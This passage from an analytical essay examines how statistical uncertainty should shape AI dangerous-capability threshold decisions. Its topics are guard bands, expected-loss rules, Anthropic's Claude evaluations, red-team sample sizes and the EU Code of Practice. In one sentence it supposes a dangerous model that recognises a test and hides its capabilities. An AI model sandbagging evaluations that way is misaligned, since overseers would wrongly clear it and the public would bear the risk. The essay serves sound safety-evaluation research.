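| 35% | about 60 |

With 45 tasks, the test would only about 17% of the time show that a model with 45% accuracy is below the threshold. It would do so reliably only for models with an accuracy of about 33% or less.

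Repeated runs don't remove the need for more tasks. With ten runs per task, and a model as consistent across runs as the LeetCode models, the evaluator would still need about 470 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has only 45 that people expected to take more than an hour, so someone would have to write and check the rest. If the threshold applied only to those 45 tasks, 14 runs of each would be enough even in the worst case.

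A developer may also not have time for a longer test. Anthropic's previous two models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored 39.5% and 43.8% on the 42-task version. When scores rise this steadily, a developer who spends months building a test to show that a model at 45% is below the threshold may finish it after the next model has passed 50%.

### Guard bands

Inspectors have the same problem when they compare an uncertain measurement of a product with a legal limit. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), which comes from a joint committee of international measurement bodies, gives their standard solutions.

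It calls a decision based on the score alone "simple acceptance", or "shared risk", because the producer and the user agree to share the consequences of wrong decisions. OIML warns that for a measurement close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%. So the two parties usually also require the measurement to be precise enough. In one scheme for checking measuring instruments, two standard uncertainties (the equivalent of two standard errors) must be no more than a third of the largest error the instrument is allowed. Anthropic's 50% rule had no such requirement.

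If that isn't good enough, the inspector adds a *guard band*, a gap between the legal limit and the measured value at which the decision changes. In *guarded acceptance*, the inspector accepts an item only if it measures better than the limit by at least this gap. With a gap of two standard uncertainties, the chance of accepting a bad item is at most 2.3%, assuming measurement errors follow a bell curve. This is the upper-limit rule, written as a fixed cut-off that everyone can see in advance.

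*Guarded rejection* puts the margin on the other side of the limit, like the lower-limit rule. In OIML's example, a radar's standard uncertainty is 2% of the measured speed and the speed limit is 100 km/h. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the law should then issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above. Similarly, a laboratory that screens animals for the steroid nandrolone has a limit of 2.00 micrograms per liter, because the substance occurs naturally in some animals, but treats a sample as suspect only at 2.37 or above.

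With a 50% threshold and a standard error of 7.4 points, guarded acceptance with two standard errors would clear only models that score below about 35%. Sonnet 4.5 scored 10 points above that cut-off. For performance on the 45 tasks themselves, the largest possible standard error would put the cut-off at 45.3%, almost exactly the model's score.

The measurement guide also shows why the score alone is a poor basis for clearing a model of dangerous capabilities. It calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Moving the cut-off reduces one only by increasing the other. Shared risk makes sense when both parties have agreed to it, but the people harmed by wrongly clearing a dangerous AI model would mostly be members of the public, who haven't.

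OIML assumes that the inspector has already corrected all known significant systematic errors. If a benchmark may be biased, both its interval and its guard band have to be wider.

### Zones and cautious bars

Some of Anthropic's other 2025 thresholds already had something like a guard band. For two long virology tasks, a score below 50% ruled out the capability that would require the next level of safeguards, a score above 80% counted as positive evidence of it, and a score in between meant more testing was necessary.

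This is better than a single line, because for a model near 50%, chance now decides between "ruled out" and "test further" rather than between no safeguards and safeguards. But the zone has a fixed width of 30 points, which Anthropic didn't derive from the test's standard error. If the danger began at 65%, each edge would be 15 points away. That margin is about right for a test with a standard error of 7.5 points, but far too small for one with a standard error of 15. If the danger began at 50%, there would be no margin at the lower edge.

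What the zones mean also depends on how the evaluator calculates the score. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the two tasks, above the upper line, but the first figure is a "max of 5" and the second a "pass@5". A model that succeeds in 35% of independent attempts at a task has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Scoring the best of several attempts is cautious when the aim is to rule out a capability, because it makes a low score less likely. But it also makes a high score weaker evidence that the model can do the task reliably.

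In another case, Anthropic built caution into the threshold itself. It set what it called a conservative bar of 0.6 on a set of AI research tasks that tested whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic was confident that a model scoring below 0.6 couldn't, and a higher score would call for closer scrutiny. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.514, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.507.

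A cautious threshold can serve as a guard band, but only if readers know how much of the margin is meant to cover chance. Anthropic gave no interval for the score of 0.514. For a one-sided 95% upper limit to stay below 0.6, the standard error must be less than about 0.052. If scores varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, that would take at least 33 independent tasks. Anthropic said the tasks covered "a handful of subareas" but did not publish the number of tasks. It also acknowledged that the line between weak and strong performance was subjective.

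A threshold can be uncertain too. Anthropic's threshold on a multiple-choice virology test was 22.1%, the average score of a group of human experts, and another group would have had a different average. When the threshold is an estimate, the standard error of the gap between it and the model's score is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The threshold's uncertainty hardly mattered for Sonnet 4.5, which scored 39.7%, but it would matter for a model that scored 25%.

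Conclusions usually rest on several tests, whose results can conflict. Sonnet 4.5 crossed some of the thresholds in a separate set of AI research tasks. For example, it sped up the training of a small language model 5.5 times, above the rule-out threshold of 4 times. Anthropic declared a few of these tasks saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the capability. It based its conclusion on the 0.514 result and a survey of its own researchers, who all agreed that the model couldn't do the work of an entry-level colleague.

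If a researcher needs every one of several skills, a model that lacks one can't replace a researcher, however well it does on the others. So there is a good argument for accepting a low score on any one skill's test as proof that the model can't replace a researcher. But each extra test, like each extra version of a model, is another chance to score low by luck. To keep the total error at 5% with three such tests, an evaluator should give each an error rate of 1.67%, which means adding 2.13 standard errors to each score instead of 1.645.

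### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Anthropic has since moved away from basing decisions on single thresholds. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in a note on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't reach the company's threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

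In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic said it would put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out". It still has to decide whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now uses the test results as part of an overall risk assessment. The model had reached the top of many of the most objective tests. The remaining evidence was trends in performance, which Anthropic called highly noisy, and its staff's opinions, which it called inherently subjective. By June, Anthropic no longer considered the automated AI research tests critical to its threshold decisions, because recent models had passed the highest line on all but one of them.

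In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, the model scored 0.79 on one of the two long virology tasks, just below the 0.80 that marks "notable" capability. An outside service had also failed in 3.33% of the trials. If every affected trial scored zero and would otherwise have earned full marks, the corrected score would be 0.82, which is above the threshold. Anthropic judged that the shortfall was not meaningful and applied the safeguards anyway, which was clearly right. Even without the failures, distinguishing 0.79 from 0.80 would take more than 1,000 trials if the trial scores had a standard deviation of 0.2.

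The next case fell on the other side of the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on the same two tasks. The 0.81 did not affect the decision to use safeguards, because Anthropic was already treating its recent models as able to help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about this, but uses the safeguards anyway. This applies the upper-limit rule to a whole body of evidence instead of one score.

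The same document shows how much the details of a test can matter near a threshold. Anthropic updated its version of the multiple-choice virology test to work with newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5's score went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Both models scored far above the expert average of 0.221 on either version. But if the threshold had been 0.57, the update would have moved Opus 5 below it and Mythos 5 above it.

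Anthropic doesn't apply the same caution to its higher thresholds. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 is below the threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty", though it restricted access to some biology capabilities as a precaution. The conclusion relies heavily on expert judgment, which has no standard error. The best available sign of the uncertainty is the experts' disagreement, which was large. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. On a test of whether the model could run influence campaigns, the score fell in the range associated with a threshold, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people.

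Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. In the April system card, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave the relevant groups "significant help", and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did in May. A model now crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence currently prevents such weapons. This may well be a better description of the danger, but Anthropic wrote it after seeing what its models could do. An interval around a score doesn't account for uncertainty about where the threshold is.

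Developers now often judge a smaller model to be below a threshold by comparing it with a larger one. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 didn't cross the threshold for automated AI research. It reached the same conclusion for Claude Sonnet 5.5 because that model is "broadly similar to or less capable" than Opus 5.5. On an index that combines many tests, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, with no interval for either. If Opus 5.5 is far below the threshold, it doesn't matter whether that small difference is real. If it's close, any mistake in the judgment about Opus 5.5 also affects the judgment about Sonnet 5.5, and the comparison adds its own error.

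Outside opinion on this loosening is divided, and the objection to it predates the 2026 rewrite. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, a commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that predefined evaluations had disappeared. The commenter said that employees would choose the tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model, and called the result more "subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous". Anthropic still used numerical thresholds for particular tests after that revision, as the Sonnet 4.5 case shows, but the complaint fits the 2026 policy better than the 2024 one.

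The research group GovAI is more sympathetic. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its analysts conclude that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. They add that the effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023.

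Anthropic is right that a single score near a threshold can't settle whether a model is dangerous. That is a reason not to rely on the score alone, but a developer could still fix a rule in advance by keeping the threshold and committing to treat the model as over it until the evidence shows otherwise. Anthropic does this for known weapons, where it found the safeguards practical. It has said that the protections it once planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide, and at those levels it relies on judgment.

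## How should the uncertainty affect a deployment decision?

How sure a developer needs to be that a model is below a threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. An interval doesn't measure this, so the developer has to assess it separately.

### The expected-loss rule

A developer can mistakenly put safeguards on a model that doesn't need them or leave them off one that does. Let the first mistake have a loss of 1 and the second a loss of L, so that L is the loss ratio. Correct decisions have zero loss. Let P be the posterior probability that the model is above the threshold.

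With safeguards, the expected loss is 1 − P, the probability that they weren't needed. Without them, it is P × L. Safeguards are the better choice when P × L is larger than 1 − P, which rearranges to

P > 1 / (1 + L).

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) derives the same rule for factories that have to approve or reject a manufacturing process.

The cut-off is 9.1% when L = 10 and just under 1% when L = 100. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probability of being above the 50% threshold was 2% if the 450 runs were treated as independent and 27% if they were treated as equivalent to only 45 independent tasks.

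| Probability | Loss ratio | Expected loss with safeguards | Expected loss without | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 0.98 | 0.2 | No safeguards |
| 2% | 100 | 0.98 | 2 | Safeguards |
| 27% | 10 | 0.73 | 2.7 | Safeguards |
| 27% | 100 | 0.73 | 27 | Safeguards |

If there is a 27% chance that the model has the capability, safeguards are the better choice for anyone who thinks missing it would be at least 2.7 times as bad as adding unneeded safeguards. At 2%, missing it would have to be at least 49 times as bad, so people who weigh the two errors differently could reasonably disagree.

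Under this version of the rule, a model 1 point above the threshold counts as just as dangerous as one 30 points above it. A developer can instead let the loss grow with the distance from the threshold and average it over the whole posterior, as *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) does when deciding whether to launch or roll back a change. If both losses are proportional to that distance, the break-even loss ratio rises from 2.7 to about 5 in the 27% case and from 49 to more than 200 in the 2% case. If Sonnet 4.5 is above the threshold, it is probably only slightly above it, so missing it would do less harm.

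### The loss ratio behind a fixed cut-off

Some people prefer a fixed standard, such as requiring less than a 5% probability that the model is above the threshold. Setting 1/(1 + L) to 5% gives L = 19, so this standard is right for someone who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as unneeded safeguards.

The other rules for comparing a score with a threshold also have loss ratios. The table assumes a flat prior and normally distributed errors.

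| Rule for applying safeguards | Lowest probability that triggers them | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The score is above the threshold | 50% | 1 |
| The one-sided 95% upper limit is above it | 5% | 19 |
| The upper end of the 95% interval is above it | 2.5% | 39 |
| The score is less than two standard errors below it | 2.3% | 43 |
| The lower end of the 95% interval is above it | 97.5% | 1/39 |

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly describes fixed thresholds and guard bands as approximations to a rule based on costs. Using the score alone, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5's software test, makes sense only if missing a capability is no worse than adding unneeded safeguards, which probably no one at Anthropic believed.

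Researchers in other fields also dispute fixed standards. Particle physicists traditionally announce a discovery when a result is five standard deviations from what they would otherwise expect. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* calls a universal standard of this kind "without foundation", because the standard should depend on prior belief and on the consequences of both kinds of error. In health economics, *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* presents the argument that a choice between treatments should depend on their average net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

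### When more testing is worth its cost

More testing is useful only if it could change the decision. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the value of new information as the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding with that information.

Suppose the probability is 27%, L is 10, and unneeded safeguards would cost $1 million. The developer should apply safeguards, with an expected loss of $730,000. A perfect test would remove that loss, so no test is worth more than that amount.

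A realistic test is worth much less. Suppose the developer could run the model on another 45 fresh tasks and combine the results with the first 45. Under a bell-curve approximation, the new results would bring the probability below the 9.1% cut-off about a third of the time, and the developer would then leave the safeguards off. In about 32% of all cases this would be right and save $1 million. In about 1.2% it would be wrong and cost $10 million. The value of the test is therefore

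0.32 × $1 million − 0.012 × $10 million = $200,000,

or about $4,400 per task. If writing, checking and running the tasks costs more than that, including the cost of any delay, the developer should apply the safeguards and stop testing. With L = 100, the same test would clear the model only about 8% of the time and would be worth about $45,000.

Testing is most valuable when the probability is close to the cut-off. If the probability is 2% and L is 10, the developer would leave safeguards off at an expected loss of $200,000, so even a perfect test is worth no more than that. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses this limit to decide when to stop searching through documents. If perfect information would cost more than it is worth, stopping is certainly right.

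Developers don't have to wait for more tests before acting. *Decision curve analysis*, which concerns medical prediction models, argues that uncertainty should guide further research but not stop people from using the option that currently looks best. For a model near a threshold, this means applying the safeguards now and removing them if later tests show they aren't needed.

### What optstop does

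*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a test early when more runs would add little. Optstop recalculates a credible interval, by default at the 97% level, as results come in. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 points, or has almost stopped narrowing. It applies these rules to repeated runs of one question and to a whole group of questions, using a hierarchical model that allows for some questions having had more runs than others.

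Pilditch tried it on nine combinations of score type and difficulty, each with about 200 questions and ten runs per question. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. Scores from the shortened tests differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 points at most. Ten runs per question is a lot, so a test with fewer planned runs would save less. Some tests stopped before the model had tried every question, one after only 54 runs. That could be a problem on a safety test where a few of the questions matter most.

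Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes, "a single rare success can be the whole point of the test". When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine combinations had a score that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

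The tool guarantees a narrow interval, but that interval may miss the true value. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a stated level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. This error may be acceptable when describing a model's performance, but the expected-loss rule requires accurate probabilities.

For a decision about a threshold, the goal is an interval that excludes the threshold, whatever its width. An interval from 48% to 53% is narrow but leaves a 50% threshold undecided, while one from 10% to 35% is wide but decides it. Pilditch also draws this distinction, and says that decision-based stopping rules suit a choice between alternatives fixed beforehand. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) offers both width-based and decision-based rules, including one that stops as soon as a model is confidently above or below a threshold. That rule would save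 the most runs on models far from the threshold and continue longer for models close to it.

### What a clean result is worth

Some safety tests look for rare events, such as a model giving harmful instructions, and often find none. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how reassuring such a result should be. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, which are meant to elicit them, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

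Whether that is low enough depends on what rate would be dangerous. Kaur compares two possibilities, that the model has a dangerous harm rate or that its rate is half as high. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result under the first possibility divided by its probability under the second. For no failures in n independent prompts, it is

[ (1 − dangerous rate) / (1 − half that rate) ]ⁿ.

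Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio close to 1 means the test barely changed the odds. The last column of the table starts from even odds, a 50% probability that the model has the dangerous rate.

| Dangerous rate | Chance of 520 clean answers at that rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 7% |
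| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

If the dangerous rate is 1%, the clean result is strong evidence that the model is safe. It is enough to justify deployment at a loss ratio of 10, where the cut-off is 9.1%, but not at a loss ratio of 100. If the dangerous rate is 0.1%, the result is almost no evidence of safety, because a dangerous model would pass the test more often than not.

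Kaur uses the expected-loss rule to calculate how many clean answers a developer needs. The odds after the test must be at most 1 to L, so a developer who starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of at most 1/L.

| Dangerous rate | Clean answers needed, L = 10 | Clean answers needed, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The number of prompts a test needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the first row. The number needed also depends on the probability of danger before the test. If that probability were 10%, 478 clean answers would be enough for L = 100 at a dangerous rate of 1%. The choice to compare the dangerous rate with half that rate matters too. If the comparison were with a model that never gives harmful answers,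 2,302 clean answers would be enough instead of 4,602.

Whether a single failure is evidence that a model is dangerous depends on which harm rate counts as dangerous. If that rate is 1%, a dangerous model would give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so seeing only one favors the lower rate. If it is 0.1%, one failure favors the dangerous rate by a factor of 1.54.

These numbers assume independent prompts. If the prompts come in families of ten with a correlation of 0.1, 520 of them provide only as much information as roughly 274 independent ones. But skilled testers can learn much more from each attempt. Kaur describes a hypothetical team whose campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers at a dangerous rate of 0.1%. To measure the 90% rate,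 the team has to try its methods on a model that definitely has the capability, and Kaur found that developers almost never report that rate. A campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the tester adapts each prompt to the previous answers.

Systematic errors limit what a test can show, however many prompts it includes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a dangerous model would pass the whole test, for example because it recognizes the test and hides what it can do. The likelihood ratio then can't fall below 0.01. Starting from even odds, the probability of danger can't fall below about 1%, so even a clean result on this test can't justify deployment if the loss ratio is above 100.

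### The release of Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), without having established that the model needed them. A model needed them if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific background make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from that threshold, so a model in doubt got the stricter ones.

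Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any earlier model. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's conclusion that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

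*Claude 4*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports one result that was close to its limit. In a trial about acquiring biological weapons, a control group scored 25%, plus or minus 13 points, and a group using Opus 4 scored 63%, also plus or minus 13. The model multiplied the score by 2.53, and the limit was 2.8. If the 13 points are 95% margins, the interval for that factor runs from about 1.4 to 4.4, and with a flat prior the probability that it is above 2.8 is roughly 36%. The interval would be wider if the 13 points are standard errors, and narrower if they only describe how much individual participants differed. At 36%, the safeguards are justified if leaving them out when they are needed would be more than 1.8 times as bad as using them when they are not.

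Anthropic didn't publish a loss ratio, but its account suggests that unneeded safeguards would do fairly little harm. The new filters targeted a narrow range of weapons information, though Anthropic expected them to block some legitimate requests and add some computing cost. The company also wanted practice with the safeguards before they became necessary. It was still testing Opus 4 and said it might remove the safeguards if the model was below the threshold. Anthropic could therefore have reversed the mistake of adding unneeded safeguards once it discovered it, but nobody can undo an attack.

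However, the decision was only partly a response to the test results. Anthropic had already decided, after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to use the safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had shown that they were necessary. The case is therefore a good example of acting under doubt, but a weaker example of how a company behaves when a borderline score would force it to add safeguards it hadn't planned.

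### What the EU Code asks for

In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models.

Developers who sign it agree to define measurable risk levels based on what models can do, including at least one that their model hasn't reached. They have to decide whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin has to account for the track record of similar assessments and for uncertainty in the assessment itself, such as when weak tools make a model look less capable than it is. It also has to allow for later improvements in the model and for safeguards that fail. If the developer can't determine that the risk is acceptable, it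 may not go ahead until it has dealt with the problem. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the upper-limit rule does.

The developer has to report to the EU's AI Office the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be, for example, a probability distribution or a word such as "moderate".

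The main tests must have "high scientific and technical rigour", which includes being as accurate as possible within the test setting, providing some information about behavior outside that setting, and giving results that others can reproduce. The Code's glossary lists using "large enough sample sizes" and measuring statistical significance and power among the ways a developer may demonstrate accuracy. It sets no sample size, confidence level or loss ratio, and the listed methods are only examples, so a developer could follow the Code without reporting an interval.

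The Code is more specific about when a developer can treat a new model as no riskier than an earlier, accepted one, which can exempt the developer from some duties. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer must add a wide enough safety margin to account for measurement errors. On a 100-question benchmark, two scores near 70% can differ by almost 13 points without the difference being statistically significant. If every statistically insignificant difference counted as negligible, a developer could get the exemption by using a small benchmark. The required safety margin suggests a stricter reading, in which a noisy comparison makes the exemption harder to get.

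### Priors and costs that nobody agrees on

The usual complaint about the expected-loss rule, and a fair one, is that nobody knows the right prior or loss ratio. In the earlier example of 70 right answers out of 100, five different priors gave probabilities from under 0.1% to 33% that the accuracy was above 75%, so the break-even loss ratio ranged from about 1,000 or more down to 2. The actual loss ratio is also uncertain, because nobody can look up the harm from a biological attack that hasn't happened, and a developer and the public may weigh that harm differently.

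*Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* (2024) describes the same difficulty in ordinary research, where scientists are told they can't find the best error rate without good information about costs and how often hypotheses are true. It considers testing at several error rates instead of looking for one ideal value. The equivalent for AI would be to report the decision under several priors and loss ratios. People who disagree about the numbers often still agree about what to do. At 27%, someone who believes L = 5 and someone who believes L = 500 both want safeguards.

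*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which link the steps leading to a harm and give each step a probability distribution. It argues that these networks can express experts' assessments as plausible ranges instead of single numbers, and that they don't need a record of past catastrophes. The results are only as good as the experts' judgment, but the method shows which judgments the conclusion depends on.

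Every rule that turns a score into a decision implies a loss ratio, even if the developer never chooses one. A developer that uses the score alone has in effect chosen L = 1, and if that ratio looks wrong once someone writes it down, the rule was already wrong.

### Room for motivated reasoning

A company that wants to release a model can choose a prior and a loss ratio that allow the release. If the probability is 27%, it only has to argue that L is 2. A fixed threshold makes this harder.

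Developers should fix the decision rule before the test. Kaur proposes that they publish the types of harm, the rates they want to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria before they decide on deployment. Under the expected-loss rule, they would also publish the priors, the loss ratio and an allowance for systematic errors. Since developers gain from a release and the public bears much of the risk, someone outside the company should help to set the loss ratio. A company that judges its own models should probably agree on the ratio once, convert it to a cut-off such as 5%, and keep that cut-off rather than argue about the losses for each new model.

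A company that fixes a rule in advance can still replace it later, as Anthropic did with its policy in February 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Because the rule was published, they could at least see what had changed, which would have been much harder if the company had made its decisions case by case.

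### A threshold is only a proxy for harm

A model that crosses a threshold on a test may still be unable to cause harm. Ho and Berg ask whether the tests AI companies use for biological weapons measure the real risk at all. A model may answer virology questions well but be little help to an amateur in a laboratory, or it may help in ways the questions don't cover.

The expected-loss rule can include this doubt if P is the probability that the model is dangerous, not just that its score is above the threshold. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 50% of models above the threshold and 5% of those below it are dangerous. A model with a 27% probability of being above the threshold then has a 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.05, or 17%, probability of being dangerous. For a model with a 2% probability of being above it, the figure is about 6%. These results are much closer together than 27% and 2% because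 the score is an imperfect indicator of danger. With L = 100, even a model that is certainly below the threshold needs safeguards, since its 5% probability of being dangerous is above the 1% cut-off.

In that situation, adding questions to the benchmark is a waste of money. The developer would learn more from studying how well the benchmark predicts real danger, for instance through trials with people.

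The order and timing of tests matter too. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) treat testing as a search for the most dangerous thing an AI model can do. They assume a test can miss a capability but can't find one that isn't there, so the result is a lower bound on how dangerous the model is. If evaluators have few tests for the more severe dangers, this estimate falls further behind as models improve, and they discover late that a model has crossed a threshold. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests for severe dangers and tests for dangers close to the current estimate.
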